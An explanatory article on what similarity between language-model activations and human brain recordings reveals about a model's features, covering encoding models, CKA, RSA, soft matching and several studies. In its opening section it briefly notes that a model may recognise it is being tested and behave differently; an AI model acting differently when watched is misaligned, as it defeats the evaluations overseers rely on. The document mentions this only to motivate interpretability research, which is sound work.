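# What similarity between language models and human brain activity shows about a model's internal features

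## The question and the terms it needs

Brain alignment is the degree to which activity inside a language model matches the brain activity of people who hear or read the same text. A language model here is a program that has learned to predict words from their context. Neuroscientists study this match mostly to learn about the brain, but we can also ask what we learn about a model if its internal activity predicts brain activity.

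Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) give a typical example in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*. They used brain scans of eight people listening to 200 two-second sentences, which Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2025) had recorded for *A Two-Dimensional Space of Linguistic Representations Shared Across Individuals*. Each person heard every sentence three times, in a scrambled order, and averaging over the repeats gives one number per sentence for each small patch of brain tissue. Lepori and colleagues ran the same sentences through Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and averaged its internal numbers over each sentence. They then fitted a regression, a formula that computes a weighted sum of the model's numbers, with the weights chosen to match the brain's numbers as closely as possible. They fitted it on four-fifths of the sentences and tested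 it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every sentence had been tested. It predicted brain activity for the test sentences better than a control that used mismatched model features. Such a formula is called an encoding model, and its accuracy on brain activity it was not fitted on is its brain score.

Even if a model's numbers predict the brain's, it does not follow that the model has the brain's features, as people who build encoding models know. A patch of cortex may pick out sentences about people without any part of the model doing the same. Jain, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation*, describe the field as stuck at the point where models predict brain responses extremely well but nobody is sure why. Lepori and colleagues mention a blunter complaint, that such studies relate one black box to another.

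Whether the inference holds matters to anyone who wants to understand models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to work out how neural networks compute, points out that two models can give identical answers by very different routes, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers can't separate these cases from outputs alone, so they look inside, but a network may work with concepts for which people have no words. A model shown to have the brain's features would be much easier to study, because people would share its concepts and decades of work on what different brain areas respond to would supply a first set of labels. If the inference fails, though, a high brain score would be misleading, because the model could be using entirely different features.

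### Activations and features

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that pass the tokens through a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a running list of numbers, a vector, and every layer adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

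h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token. The numbers that a model computes for a given text, one vector per token at each layer, are its activations. In Gemma-2-2B each residual-stream vector has 2,304 entries, and Lepori and colleagues took theirs mainly from layer 12.

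Because layers add to the stream, information that enters it can stay there even if no later layer uses it.

A single entry of an activation vector, called a neuron, seldom corresponds to anything a person could name, and often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that a model represents. They usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. An activation vector is then roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is active. Projecting the vector onto one of these directions measures how strongly a text expresses that feature. Barez and colleagues regard this account as a useful approximation that works well for many properties but has known exceptions. They also call something a feature only if it affects the model's behaviour.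 The looser definition, without that requirement, is better for thinking about brains because it leaves open whether a feature affects behaviour.

If every feature had to be perpendicular to every other, Gemma-2-2B could hold at most 2,304 features at one layer. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) explored in very small networks, models store many more by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. There is plenty of room for this because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, features that overlap interfere with each other. In an example from *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), five features lie in a plane, and their directions form a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring features are both active at full strength, projecting onto one of them gives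 1.31 instead of the correct value, 1. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest case. Two independent features, f₁ and f₂, are each on (1) or off (0), and the network stores both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means the first is on, and a negative h means the second is on. The scheme fails only when both are on, because h is then 0, the same as when both are off. If each feature is on with probability p, a formula that treats positive and negative values of h separately recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 99% when p is 0.01. A linear formula recovers exactly half, however rare the features are. Encoding models are usually linear, so a low brain score does not show that the model lacks the information.

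Shi and colleagues also warn against inferring superposition from neurons that respond to several things. Suppose two features lie on perpendicular directions, each aligned with one neuron. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and nothing has been lost. Superposition in full-sized language models is still a hypothesis, though a widely held one.

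Researchers try to undo it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. The SAE converts each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Lepori and colleagues used two SAEs, one with about 16,000 entries and the other with about 32,000. Each entry has its own direction in activation space, and the SAE is trained so that adding up the directions of the active entries, each scaled by its value, approximately reproduces the original vector. Researchers don't specify in advance what the entries stand for. After training, people look at the texts on which an entry is highest and name it. For example, one entry in the larger SAE is high on passages such as a caption about a singer who had run for president of Haiti, and Lepori and colleagues labelled it "people".

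These entries are estimates of the model's features and may be inaccurate. An SAE can split one feature of the network into several entries. Shi and colleagues also cite a finding that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### What the brain recordings contain

Most of the studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the blood. Oxygen levels rise in a piece of brain tissue after its neurons have been active and peak roughly five seconds later. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, cubes typically one to three millimetres across that each hold hundreds of thousands of neurons. This is fine spatial detail by the standards of brain imaging, but the signal changes slowly. People speak two or three words a second, so the responses to neighbouring words overlap.

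Unlike fMRI, magnetoencephalography (MEG) tracks brain activity millisecond by millisecond, but it locates that activity less precisely, often only to within a centimetre or so. Its sensors sit outside the head and pick up the magnetic fields that arise when many neurons are active together. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) describes the response to a written word as starting in the visual cortex about 100 milliseconds after the word appears and spreading through temporal and frontal areas between 150 and 500 milliseconds. fMRI merges these stages because the signal in each voxel rises and falls slowly.

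Electrocorticography (ECoG) measures brain activity to within milliseconds and millimetres, because its electrodes lie directly on the surface of the brain. Only surgical patients have these electrodes, and doctors place them only where treatment requires. For *A shared model-based linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts*, for example, Zada, Goldstein and colleagues recorded five pairs of epilepsy patients in conversation.

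All three methods add up the activity of many neurons, so researchers have to infer a brain's features from the recordings, just as they have to infer a model's features.

Many studies look only at the language network, a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left side. According to Tuckute and colleagues, it supports both understanding and producing language, whether spoken, written or signed, across very different languages. Its boundaries vary from person to person, so researchers usually locate it separately in each participant by comparing responses to sentences with responses to strings of made-up words and keeping the voxels that show the largest difference. A match between a model and these voxels is more interesting than a match with the auditory cortex, because the auditory cortex responds to the sound of speech regardless of its meaning.

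### Present, same features, used

Suppose a model's activations predict activity in a patch of cortex that responds more strongly when a sentence is about a person. At least three things might then be true of the model.

The information may be *present*, meaning that someone could work out from the activations for a new sentence whether it is about a person. The model and the brain may carry the information in the *same features*, meaning that each has an individual feature for "about a person" and the two correspond. The information may be *used*, meaning that changing it inside the model changes the model's output.

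A brain score bears most directly on whether a feature is present in the model, but it can mislead about which feature that is. For example, sentences about people tend to contain pronouns, so a regression can predict cortical activity fairly well from the model's encoding of pronouns, even if the model has no feature for "about a person".

Even if a model and a brain region carry the same information, they may not divide it into the same features. The larger SAE dictionary in Lepori and colleagues' study has one entry for descriptions of public figures, one for possessive pronouns, and one for informal talk about emotions and relationships. If these correspond to real features of the model, and a patch of cortex responds to people in general, a weighted sum of the three may closely track the cortex's activity. The regression would then succeed even though no single feature of the model matches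 what the cortex responds to. The mismatch can also run the other way. A voxel may mix several populations of neurons that each respond to something narrower, in which case "about a person" is a feature of the measurement and not of the brain.

Even if a model's features correspond one to one with the brain's, the model may not use them to produce its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2021) describes a tiny network with an unused feature. The network adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its hidden layer computes three values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second value and gives the other two a weight of zero. The hidden layer encodes i + j perfectly, and i + j looks like a sensible intermediate step, but changing it has no effect on the output. If a brain solved the same problem by first computing i + j, it would share that feature with the network,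 even though the network's output doesn't depend on it.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes the same point with the example of letters dropped into a pond. The right apparatus might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. To test whether the model uses the person feature, one could erase its direction from the activations and see whether "who" becomes less probable relative to "which" after "the neighbour". If the probabilities don't change, the feature plays no part in that choice, though it may affect others.

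Trained networks also show a gap between the information that can be read from their activations and the information they use. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed linguistic properties from the activations of the language model BERT and found no correlation between how easily a property could be read out and how much the model depended on it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, swapping some activations changes the model's answer even though hardly any information about the count can be read from them.

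The three claims, then, don't form a ranking in which each implies the ones below it. A model can use a feature that has no counterpart in any brain, and that feature may be the one that someone worried about the model's behaviour would most want to find. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a finer, six-level scale, and they also deny that each level always implies the ones below it. Their scale has a separate level for identification, which means recovering the feature directions themselves and not just the values they carry. The claim that a model and a brain have the same features requires identification in both.

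We therefore have to judge each kind of evidence about brain alignment by the claim it supports. Researchers can show that a model uses a feature only by intervening on the model, and brain recordings can't replace that intervention. To show that the model and the brain have the same features, they need a comparison that would give a different result if the features differed. Whether a regression meets this requirement depends on what its score measures.

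## What linear prediction and similarity scores measure

A regression can predict a brain region's activity from a mixture of a model's features, even if none of them is a feature of that region. Similarity scores compare the distances between sentences in the model with the distances between them in the brain, and those distances depend mostly on whichever features are largest. Both problems follow, with a few lines of algebra, from how researchers compute the scores.

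### Building an encoding model

Suppose a volunteer listens to a story in an fMRI scanner that records every voxel every two seconds. Researchers first have to align the model's token vectors with the scans. They assign each token to the scan under way when the speaker says the word, then combine the vectors from each scan, for instance by averaging them. At two or three words a second, each average covers four to six words. They may also drop a few scans at either end. The code published with *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models* has a setting for this, because the first scans tend to contain artefacts from the onset of the sound. With single sentences, as in Lepori and colleagues' study, one average per sentence is enough.

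This averaging already favours features that stay active throughout a passage. A feature that is strong on only one word in five keeps a fifth of its strength, while one that stays on for the whole passage, such as a feature for its topic, keeps all of it.

Because the blood response lags by several seconds, the words presented during one scan mostly affect later scans. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025), a tutorial on the method, handles the lag by including several copies of the features, each shifted by a different delay. In its example, the response 30 seconds into a recording depends on the features at 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 seconds. Each copy has its own weights, which allows for voxels that respond at different speeds. For Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 numbers, five delays would mean 11,520 weights per voxel, and a typical scan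 has about 100,000 voxels.

Let X be the table of features, with one row per scan or sentence and one column per number, and let y be the activity of one voxel. The aim is to find weights w that bring Xw close to y. Encoding studies commonly use ridge regression, which picks the w that minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a regression with more columns than rows can reproduce its training data exactly, including the noise. This would happen in Lepori and colleagues' regressions, which were each trained on 160 sentences with 2,304 numbers per sentence from Gemma-2-2B. To choose λ, researchers try several values and keep the one that best predicts held-out parts of the training data. They often do this separately for each voxel, as in *Stacked regressions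 and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps*.

The brain score on held-out samples is usually the correlation r between predicted and recorded activity, or R², the share of the variance that the prediction accounts for. Predictions with the right shape but the wrong scale lower R² but not r. With continuous stories, both scores can change a great deal depending on which samples are held out.

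Even a perfect model would fall short of r = 1, because part of what a scanner records is noise. Researchers estimate the best possible score, called the noise ceiling, by presenting the same stimulus several times. An encoding model makes the same prediction each time, so it can only account for activity that recurs. The share of variance that recurs, called the explainable variance, is the highest R² any model could reach, and its square root is the highest r.

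Suppose a quarter of the variance in a voxel's response recurs from one hearing to the next. Averaging three hearings, as in the recordings of Tuckute and colleagues, cuts the noise variance to a third. The explainable share of the variance rises to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, and the ceiling on r is its square root, 0.71. If an encoding model reaches r = 0.35, dividing by the ceiling gives a normalised score of about 0.5. The model then explains about a quarter of the explainable variance, not half, and about an eighth of the variance in the averaged recording. Dividing by the ceiling also magnifies any error in estimating it, especially in noisy voxels, where the ceiling is low.

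Dupré la Tour and colleagues conclude that if an encoding model predicts a voxel's activity, some of the information in the model's features is also present in that activity. Successful prediction does not show that most or all of the information is.

### What the regression leaves open

Take any invertible matrix A and multiply the activations by it. Every column of the new table XA is a mixture of the old columns, so the individual numbers may now mean something quite different. But the weights A⁻¹w give

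(XA)(A⁻¹w) = Xw

which is exactly the old prediction. Without a penalty, then, the two models get the same brain score on every voxel. The score depends only on the space that the columns span, meaning all the response patterns that one can build as weighted sums of them. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, draw the same conclusion: unpenalised encoding models compare spaces, and anyone can re-express the winning model with a different set of features.

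If a model is wide enough, even the space its features span doesn't affect scores that are unchanged by invertible linear transformations. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves that two models get the same such score against any third system once each has as many independent columns as there are samples. For example, a table of random numbers with 2,304 columns would fit brain responses to 160 training sentences as perfectly as Gemma-2-2B does, though it would fail on new sentences.

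The regression also runs in one direction, from model to brain. If a model has the feature needed to predict a voxel's response, plus a thousand others that no voxel responds to, the regression can give those thousand a weight of zero. The extra features don't lower the score, except by making the regression harder to fit with limited data. A brain score therefore provides very little information about the parts of a model that don't help with prediction.

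With a ridge penalty, replacing X with XA can change the score, though the score still doesn't depend on individual features. The penalty for the same prediction changes from λ‖w‖² to λ‖A⁻¹w‖². If A is a rotation, the weights keep their length, so neither the penalty nor the ridge predictions change. But if A shrinks a feature to a tenth of its size, the feature needs a weight ten times as large, and the penalty on that weight is a hundred times as large.

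We can see the effect exactly for a feature x that is uncorrelated with the model's other features. Its best weight is

w = (x·y) / (x·x + λ)

so the penalty multiplies the ordinary weight by x·x/(x·x + λ). A feature whose sum of squares is far above λ is almost unaffected. One whose sum of squares is far below λ almost disappears from the prediction, even if it is exactly what the voxel responds to.

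The penalty is mathematically the same as assuming, before seeing any data, that the weights follow a bell curve around zero. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte count this assumption as part of the hypothesis under test. Because the best λ is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance, the test of a given model differs slightly from voxel to voxel. A noisy voxel needs a stronger penalty than a clean one, so its score depends more on the model's largest features.

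### Comparing distances: RSA and CKA

RSA and CKA measure how closely the similarities between sentences in the model match those in the brain, without fitting any weights.

For RSA, researchers compute the distance between every pair of sentences in each system. With squared Euclidean distances, sentences i and j in the model are

d(i, j) = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

apart, where xᵢ is the row of X for sentence i. The RSA score is the correlation between the model's list of distances and the brain's. Some researchers measure distance by correlation instead, or compare only the rank order of the distances.

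Linear CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing neural networks, starts from the products between sentences. If X holds the model's activations and Y the brain's, both with the mean of each column subtracted, then XXᵀ and YYᵀ list how similar each pair of sentences is in each system. CKA measures how well the two lists agree:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Euclidean distances can be calculated from XXᵀ, so the two methods use the same information.

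Rotating the features changes neither score. If U is a rotation, then (XU)(XU)ᵀ = XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, because UUᵀ is the identity. Stretching one feature relative to the others does change both scores, because neither involves fitting weights that could undo the stretching.

### Four models and one voxel

Suppose four sentences differ in two features, a and b. Feature a is 1 for the first two sentences and −1 for the last two, so a = (1, 1, −1, −1). Feature b alternates between 1 and −1, so b = (1, −1, 1, −1). A voxel responds to a + b, which is (2, 0, 0, −2). Four tiny models store the features differently, and model Q stores model P's features rotated by 45 degrees.

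| Model | Numbers it holds | Best unpenalised prediction of the voxel (r) | CKA with P | CKA with R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | a, b | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Q | (a + b)/√2, (b − a)/√2 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| R | 10a, b | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| S | a | 0.71 | 0.71 | above 0.999 |

The regression predicts the voxel perfectly from P with weights 1 and 1, from Q with weights √2 and 0, and from R with weights 0.1 and 1. It can't predict the voxel perfectly from S, because S lacks b.

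CKA groups the models differently. It scores R and S as practically identical, at 100/√(100² + 1²), although S lacks a feature needed to predict the voxel. The score is this high because a accounts for 100 times as much of R's variance as b does, and CKA squares these shares. P and R contain the same two features but score only 0.71, the same to two decimals as P and S, so enlarging a tenfold lowers the score about as much as deleting b. RSA with squared Euclidean distances gives the same pattern, with 0.51 for P and R and above 0.999 for R and S.

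Ridge regression falls between the two. With λ = 4, it still predicts the voxel's pattern perfectly from P and Q, but from R it predicts 0.99a + 0.5b, which correlates with the voxel at 0.95. With λ = 40, the correlation for R drops to 0.77, not far above the 0.71 for S.

Researchers often rescale every column to the same variance before fitting, as Dupré la Tour and colleagues do, which would turn R back into P. But rescaling wouldn't remove the difference in size between a and b if someone had first rotated R by 45 degrees. The columns would then be (10a + b)/√2 and (b − 10a)/√2, which already have equal variance, and a would still be ten times as large as b. The rotated case is the realistic one because features in language models rarely line up with single neurons.

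A low CKA also doesn't show that something is missing. Suppose we add a third number to P, equal to ten times c = (1, −1, −1, 1), which is uncorrelated with both a and b. The enlarged model still predicts the voxel perfectly, but its CKA with the original P is 0.014.

Perfect prediction from P, Q or R shows that one can read a + b from the model, but not that one can read a or b individually. A model that held only the sum would predict the voxel just as well, yet it would give the second and third sentences the same value, 0, although they differ in both features. High CKA is even weaker evidence that information is present, as R and S show.

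P and Q are the relevant pair for the claim that a model and a brain have the *same features*. If a brain region had one group of neurons for a and another for b, P would have the region's features and Q would not. Yet ridge regression, CKA and RSA with Euclidean distances always give P and Q identical scores, however much data is used.

None of the formulas includes the model's output, so the scores can't show that the model uses a feature. If later layers of P ignored b, as the output ignored i + j in the adding network, every score would stay the same. A score can also change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Kornblith and colleagues point out that replacing X with XA, and the next layer's weights W with A⁻¹W, leaves that layer's output unchanged. Rescaling features this way could lower a model's CKA with the brain.

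### What a high similarity score guarantees

Despite these examples, CKA has a precise connection to what one can read from a system. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proved this by considering linear readouts of a target z, a list with one number per sentence. One readout is fitted to the model and another to the brain, with a penalty only on the size of the weights. Their agreement is measured by multiplying the two readouts sentence by sentence and adding up the products. The average agreement over random targets that are uncorrelated across sentences and have equal variance is, after normalisation, exactly linear CKA.

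Penalizing the size of the readout instead of the weights gives a score based on canonical correlation analysis, which ignores scale. Ridge regression combines the two penalties. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) makes the general point that similarity depends on which readouts are allowed, so two systems that appear different under a rigid readout may be identical under a more flexible one.

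Harvey and colleagues' guarantee is weak for our purposes because it concerns an average over random targets. In that average, a question such as "is this sentence about a person?" counts for no more than an arbitrary labelling. If the target is b, the readout from S is zero for every sentence while the readout from R follows b, so the two readouts don't agree at all. Agreement about a far outweighs this failure in the average.

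Harvey and colleagues also studied the Procrustes distance, the distance that remains after rotating one system's activations as close as possible to the other's. If this distance is small, the average difference between readouts must be small too. The reverse holds only if the two systems differ along few dimensions. Procrustes distance is therefore the stricter test, but rotation still doesn't change it, so it can't distinguish P from Q.

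Counting large features more can reasonably be defended for the brain, where activity is noisy. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte show that, when the noise is Gaussian, a feature's variance determines how reliably a linear readout can recover it, so a small feature is harder to use. This defence is weaker for a language model, whose activations contain hardly any random noise. A later layer can read b from R as exactly as it reads a by giving b a larger weight.

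In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how high a similarity score must be before the information that matters for a task is present. They used electrode recordings from five experiments with monkeys. In two of these, the animals watched coloured moving dots and had to respond to either the colour or the motion. The researchers started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to make them more similar to the recordings. As they did this, they tested how accurately a decoder could read task information from the adjusted numbers, such as whether colour or motion was relevant on that trial.

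They found no threshold that works across measures or datasets. For one set of recordings, the score at which the adjusted numbers held about 90% of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to nearly 1 across six measures. A Procrustes-based score of 0.5 was enough for those recordings, but another dataset needed more than 0.8. On that second dataset, CKA and linear regression without a penalty or held-out data both gave scores close to 1 while the decoder still did worse on the adjusted numbers than on the real recordings. Holding out data and adding a ridge penalty didn't reliably solve the problem, because at some penalty strengths the score approached 1 while task information was still missing.

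Much of this follows from how the scores are calculated. Cloos and colleagues divided each dataset into principal components, the uncorrelated directions that together make up its variance, and replaced one component at a time with noise. CKA fell by an amount roughly proportional to the square of that component's variance. So if one component holds half of a system's variance and fifty others hold 1% each, a copy that lacks all fifty still has a CKA of 0.99 with the original. The Procrustes-based score is more sensitive to small components, but it still gives 0.94 for R and S.

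The experiment shows that a high score can occur without the task information, so a score of 0.9 does not prove that a model contains a particular piece of information. It does not show how often this happens with trained models, because these datasets, unlike a language model trained on text, were built to achieve high scores. The experiment also did not involve language.

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) report a more favourable result for CKA in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*. They compared 19 vision models on 20 sets of images to see which similarity measures agree best with similarity in behaviour. CKA and Procrustes did best, and linear prediction did only moderately well. However, they measured behaviour by the classifications of linear readouts trained on each model's activations. Given what Harvey and colleagues proved,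 we should expect CKA to do well on such a test.

Low scores can also mislead, because recordings cover only a small sample of neurons. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that a widely used estimate of CKA, which corrects only for the limited number of stimuli, is too low when few neurons are recorded. The error grows as activity spreads over more dimensions. For two perfectly aligned systems with 300 dimensions each and 200 recorded neurons from each, the paper's formula gives an expected CKA of about 0.4 instead of 1. The paper provides a corrected estimate, but in studies that don't correct for this, a low score may be due more to the small number of recorded neurons than to a difference between the model and the brain.

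### Scores that depend on individual units

To separate P from Q, we need a score that changes under rotation. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) groups measures by which changes leave them unaffected. Some stay the same under any invertible linear change, and others, like CKA, stay the same under rotation and overall scaling. The strictest stay the same under little more than a reordering of the neurons.

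A simple measure of this kind pairs each unit in one system with its most correlated partner in the other and averages the correlations. The score can be misleadingly high when the second system is large, because a large system contains a highly correlated partner for almost any unit. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives an example of two small networks that have nothing in common but both match a third perfectly, because the third contains the units of both.

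Their own measure, soft matching, requires every unit on both sides to take part equally. If one system has N units and the other has M, each unit in the first distributes a total weight of 1/N among possible partners, and each unit in the second receives a total of 1/M. The score is the highest value of

Σ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

that any such distribution can reach, where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i and unit j and Pᵢⱼ is the weight on that pair. When both systems have the same number of units, this amounts to finding the best one-to-one pairing and averaging its correlations.

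Soft matching reverses CKA's results for the four models. P and R score 1, because the correlation between two units doesn't depend on how large their values are. P and Q score 0.71, because each of Q's numbers mixes a and b. S scores 0.5 with both P and R, because its one unit has to match a and b equally.

Such a measure is worthwhile only if individual units mean something. If a network's axes were arbitrary, rotating its activations would not change how well its units matched another network's. Khosla and Williams tested this on image-recognition networks by gradually rotating one network's activations towards a random set of axes. The soft-matching score fell steadily, including for networks with different designs or training images. The networks had therefore converged on similar units to some extent.

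Khosla and Williams suggest that the cause is the nonlinear step in these networks. This step acts on each unit separately, often setting negative values to zero, so the original axes differ from other directions. It is less clear that the same holds for a transformer's residual stream, because layers add their results to it without such a step.

They also compared four vision networks with fMRI responses to 1,000 images in three parts of the visual system. Linear prediction gave similar scores to every combination of network and brain area. Soft matching gave convolutional networks higher scores than transformers in the ventral stream, which is thought to support object recognition, and scored all four networks higher there than in the other two areas. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha, Khosla and colleagues (2026)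 similarly found that RSA, CKA and soft matching all separated 35 vision models by design and training method more clearly than linear prediction did. Flexible regression apparently hides real differences between systems, although a score can distinguish designs well without showing which features they share.

Because soft matching is strict, it can miss features that two models share when those features are in superposition. The models may pack identical features into their neurons in different ways, so that no neuron in one corresponds to any neuron in the other. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports that different packings of the same features lower both soft-matching and regression scores, and that replacing neurons with the entries of a sparse autoencoder typically raises them again. For P and Q, an ideal autoencoder would recover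 a and b from both, and their soft-matching score would rise from 0.71 to 1. With real models, the reliability of the result depends on how accurately the autoencoder's entries capture the models' features.

Nobody can yet do the same for the brain at this scale. The units in an fMRI comparison are voxels. Suppose a voxel responds to a + b and contains one group of neurons that responds to a and another that responds to b. The voxel's best match is then the first number in Q, even though P is the model that has the same features as the neurons.

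## What studies predicting brain activity from language models have found

Most of the evidence on brain alignment comes from encoding models, whose scores can't distinguish between two sets of features that span the same space. Researchers have still used these scores to draw conclusions about what language models encode, and even about the stages in which they process text.

### Using the brain to interpret a model

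Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)*, proposed using brain recordings to find out what a language model represents. Researchers usually do this with labelled examples, for instance by trying to predict each word's part of speech from the model's activations. This works badly for high-level meaning, which is hard to label. The brain represents such meaning, so Toneva and Wehbe used brain activity instead of labels. They reasoned that if a layer predicts activity in a brain region with a well-understood function, the layer shares information with that region.

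Toneva and Wehbe used fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter novel, one word every half second, and MEG recordings of three people reading the same chapter. They gave the text to four models: the recurrent network ELMo, the transformers BERT and Transformer-XL, and the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which averages word vectors. An earlier experiment had found that some language areas respond consistently even to disconnected words, while others do so only for connected text. Given ten words of context, ELMo, BERT and Transformer-XL predicted activity in both kinds of area. USE predicted activity in only a small part of the areas that require connected text and did poorly elsewhere. They concluded that USE, unlike the other models, does not retain information about the most recent words.

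They also checked the method on a case where they knew the answer, since ELMo's vector for a word should contain information about the word's length. As expected, the vector and the number of letters predicted a shared part of the MEG signal over the visual cortex, starting about 100 milliseconds after the word appeared.

The method depends on knowing what a brain region does. Toneva and Wehbe warn that one region can take part in several processes, so a layer that predicts the region's activity might share information with any of them. They therefore interpreted a match only where earlier work had established the region's function for a similar task, or where a known property of the text predicted the same part of the signal.

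In their most ambitious test, they altered BERT so that one layer at a time gave all tokens equal weight, whereas attention normally gives some tokens more weight than others. Doing this in any of the first six layers improved that layer's predictions of brain activity for contexts of up to 25 words. They then tested the altered models on 13 grammar tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are" after "the game that the guard hates". They report that the altered models did significantly better than the original on eight tasks and about equally well on four.

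However, no single altered model won all eight tests. The model with layer 1 altered won two, the one with layer 2 altered won two, and the one with layer 6 altered won four. The original and all three altered models have an average accuracy between 88% and 89% over the 13 tests. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that making a model more brain-like improves its grammar overall.

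### Word prediction and brain scores

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, tested how well 43 language models predicted three sets of brain recordings. The best model, GPT2-XL, reached the noise ceiling on one set, although later reanalyses attribute much of that score to the choice of test sentences and to simple properties of the text. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the brain recordings better. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that predictive processing "fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms in the human brain". They also found that a model's architecture contributes substantially to the match.

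Existing language models differ in size, design and training text, which makes it hard to say why one predicts brain activity better than another. For *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King therefore trained 36 small transformers on the same Wikipedia text. They tested the networks at 100 stages of training against fMRI and MEG recordings of 102 people reading 400 Dutch sentences. Networks that predicted words more accurately had higher brain scores, and the average correlation between accuracy and brain score was 0.57 for fMRI and 0.77 for MEG. Word-prediction accuracy accounted for more of the differences in brain scores than the amount of training, the choice of layer or the network's design.

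However, untrained networks, whose weights are random, also scored above chance. Their average fMRI score was 0.019, compared with 0.048 for a middle layer of a trained network and an estimated ceiling of 0.060. Among networks trained to predict the next word, fMRI scores were highest at 32% accuracy and MEG scores at 43%. The most accurate networks reached 46% and had significantly lower brain scores.

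### A shared goal or a wide range of features

Researchers disagree about why language models predict brain activity. One explanation is that brains and models both learn by predicting upcoming words. This fits predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and corrects itself when a prediction fails. Supporters cite *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein et al., 2022), which reports that brain activity just before a word begins carries information about the model's vector for that word.

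Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, tested whether the brain predicts further ahead than the next word. Using fMRI recordings of 304 people listening to stories, they first predicted brain activity from GPT-2's activations for the current word, then added GPT-2's activations for a window of seven upcoming words. This raised brain scores by 23% on average, with the largest gain when the window ended eight words ahead, about three seconds later in the story. Adding random vectors instead did not help.

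Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery*, argue instead that language models predict brain activity because they have discovered a wide range of linguistic features. A model has to learn about parts of speech, topics, what pronouns refer to and much else to predict words well, but in their view word prediction is only one way to discover these features.

To test this, Antonello and Huth took 97 sets of vectors from language models, translation models, word embeddings and networks that label text, and used each set to predict fMRI recordings of five people listening to podcasts. As in the earlier studies, brain scores correlated strongly with the ability to predict the next word (r = 0.85). But brain scores correlated just as strongly with a measure of how general each set was (r = 0.86). Antonello and Huth computed this measure by compressing ordinary word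 vectors into the 20 numbers most useful for reproducing one set, then testing how well those numbers could reproduce the other 96.

They also measured how well each set could reproduce the internal activations of a model that translates English into German, and this measure correlated with brain scores at 0.78. None of the listeners spoke fluent German, so the correlation is not good evidence that their brains were translating the stories. Antonello and Huth argue that the correlation with word prediction is no better evidence that their brains were predicting words.

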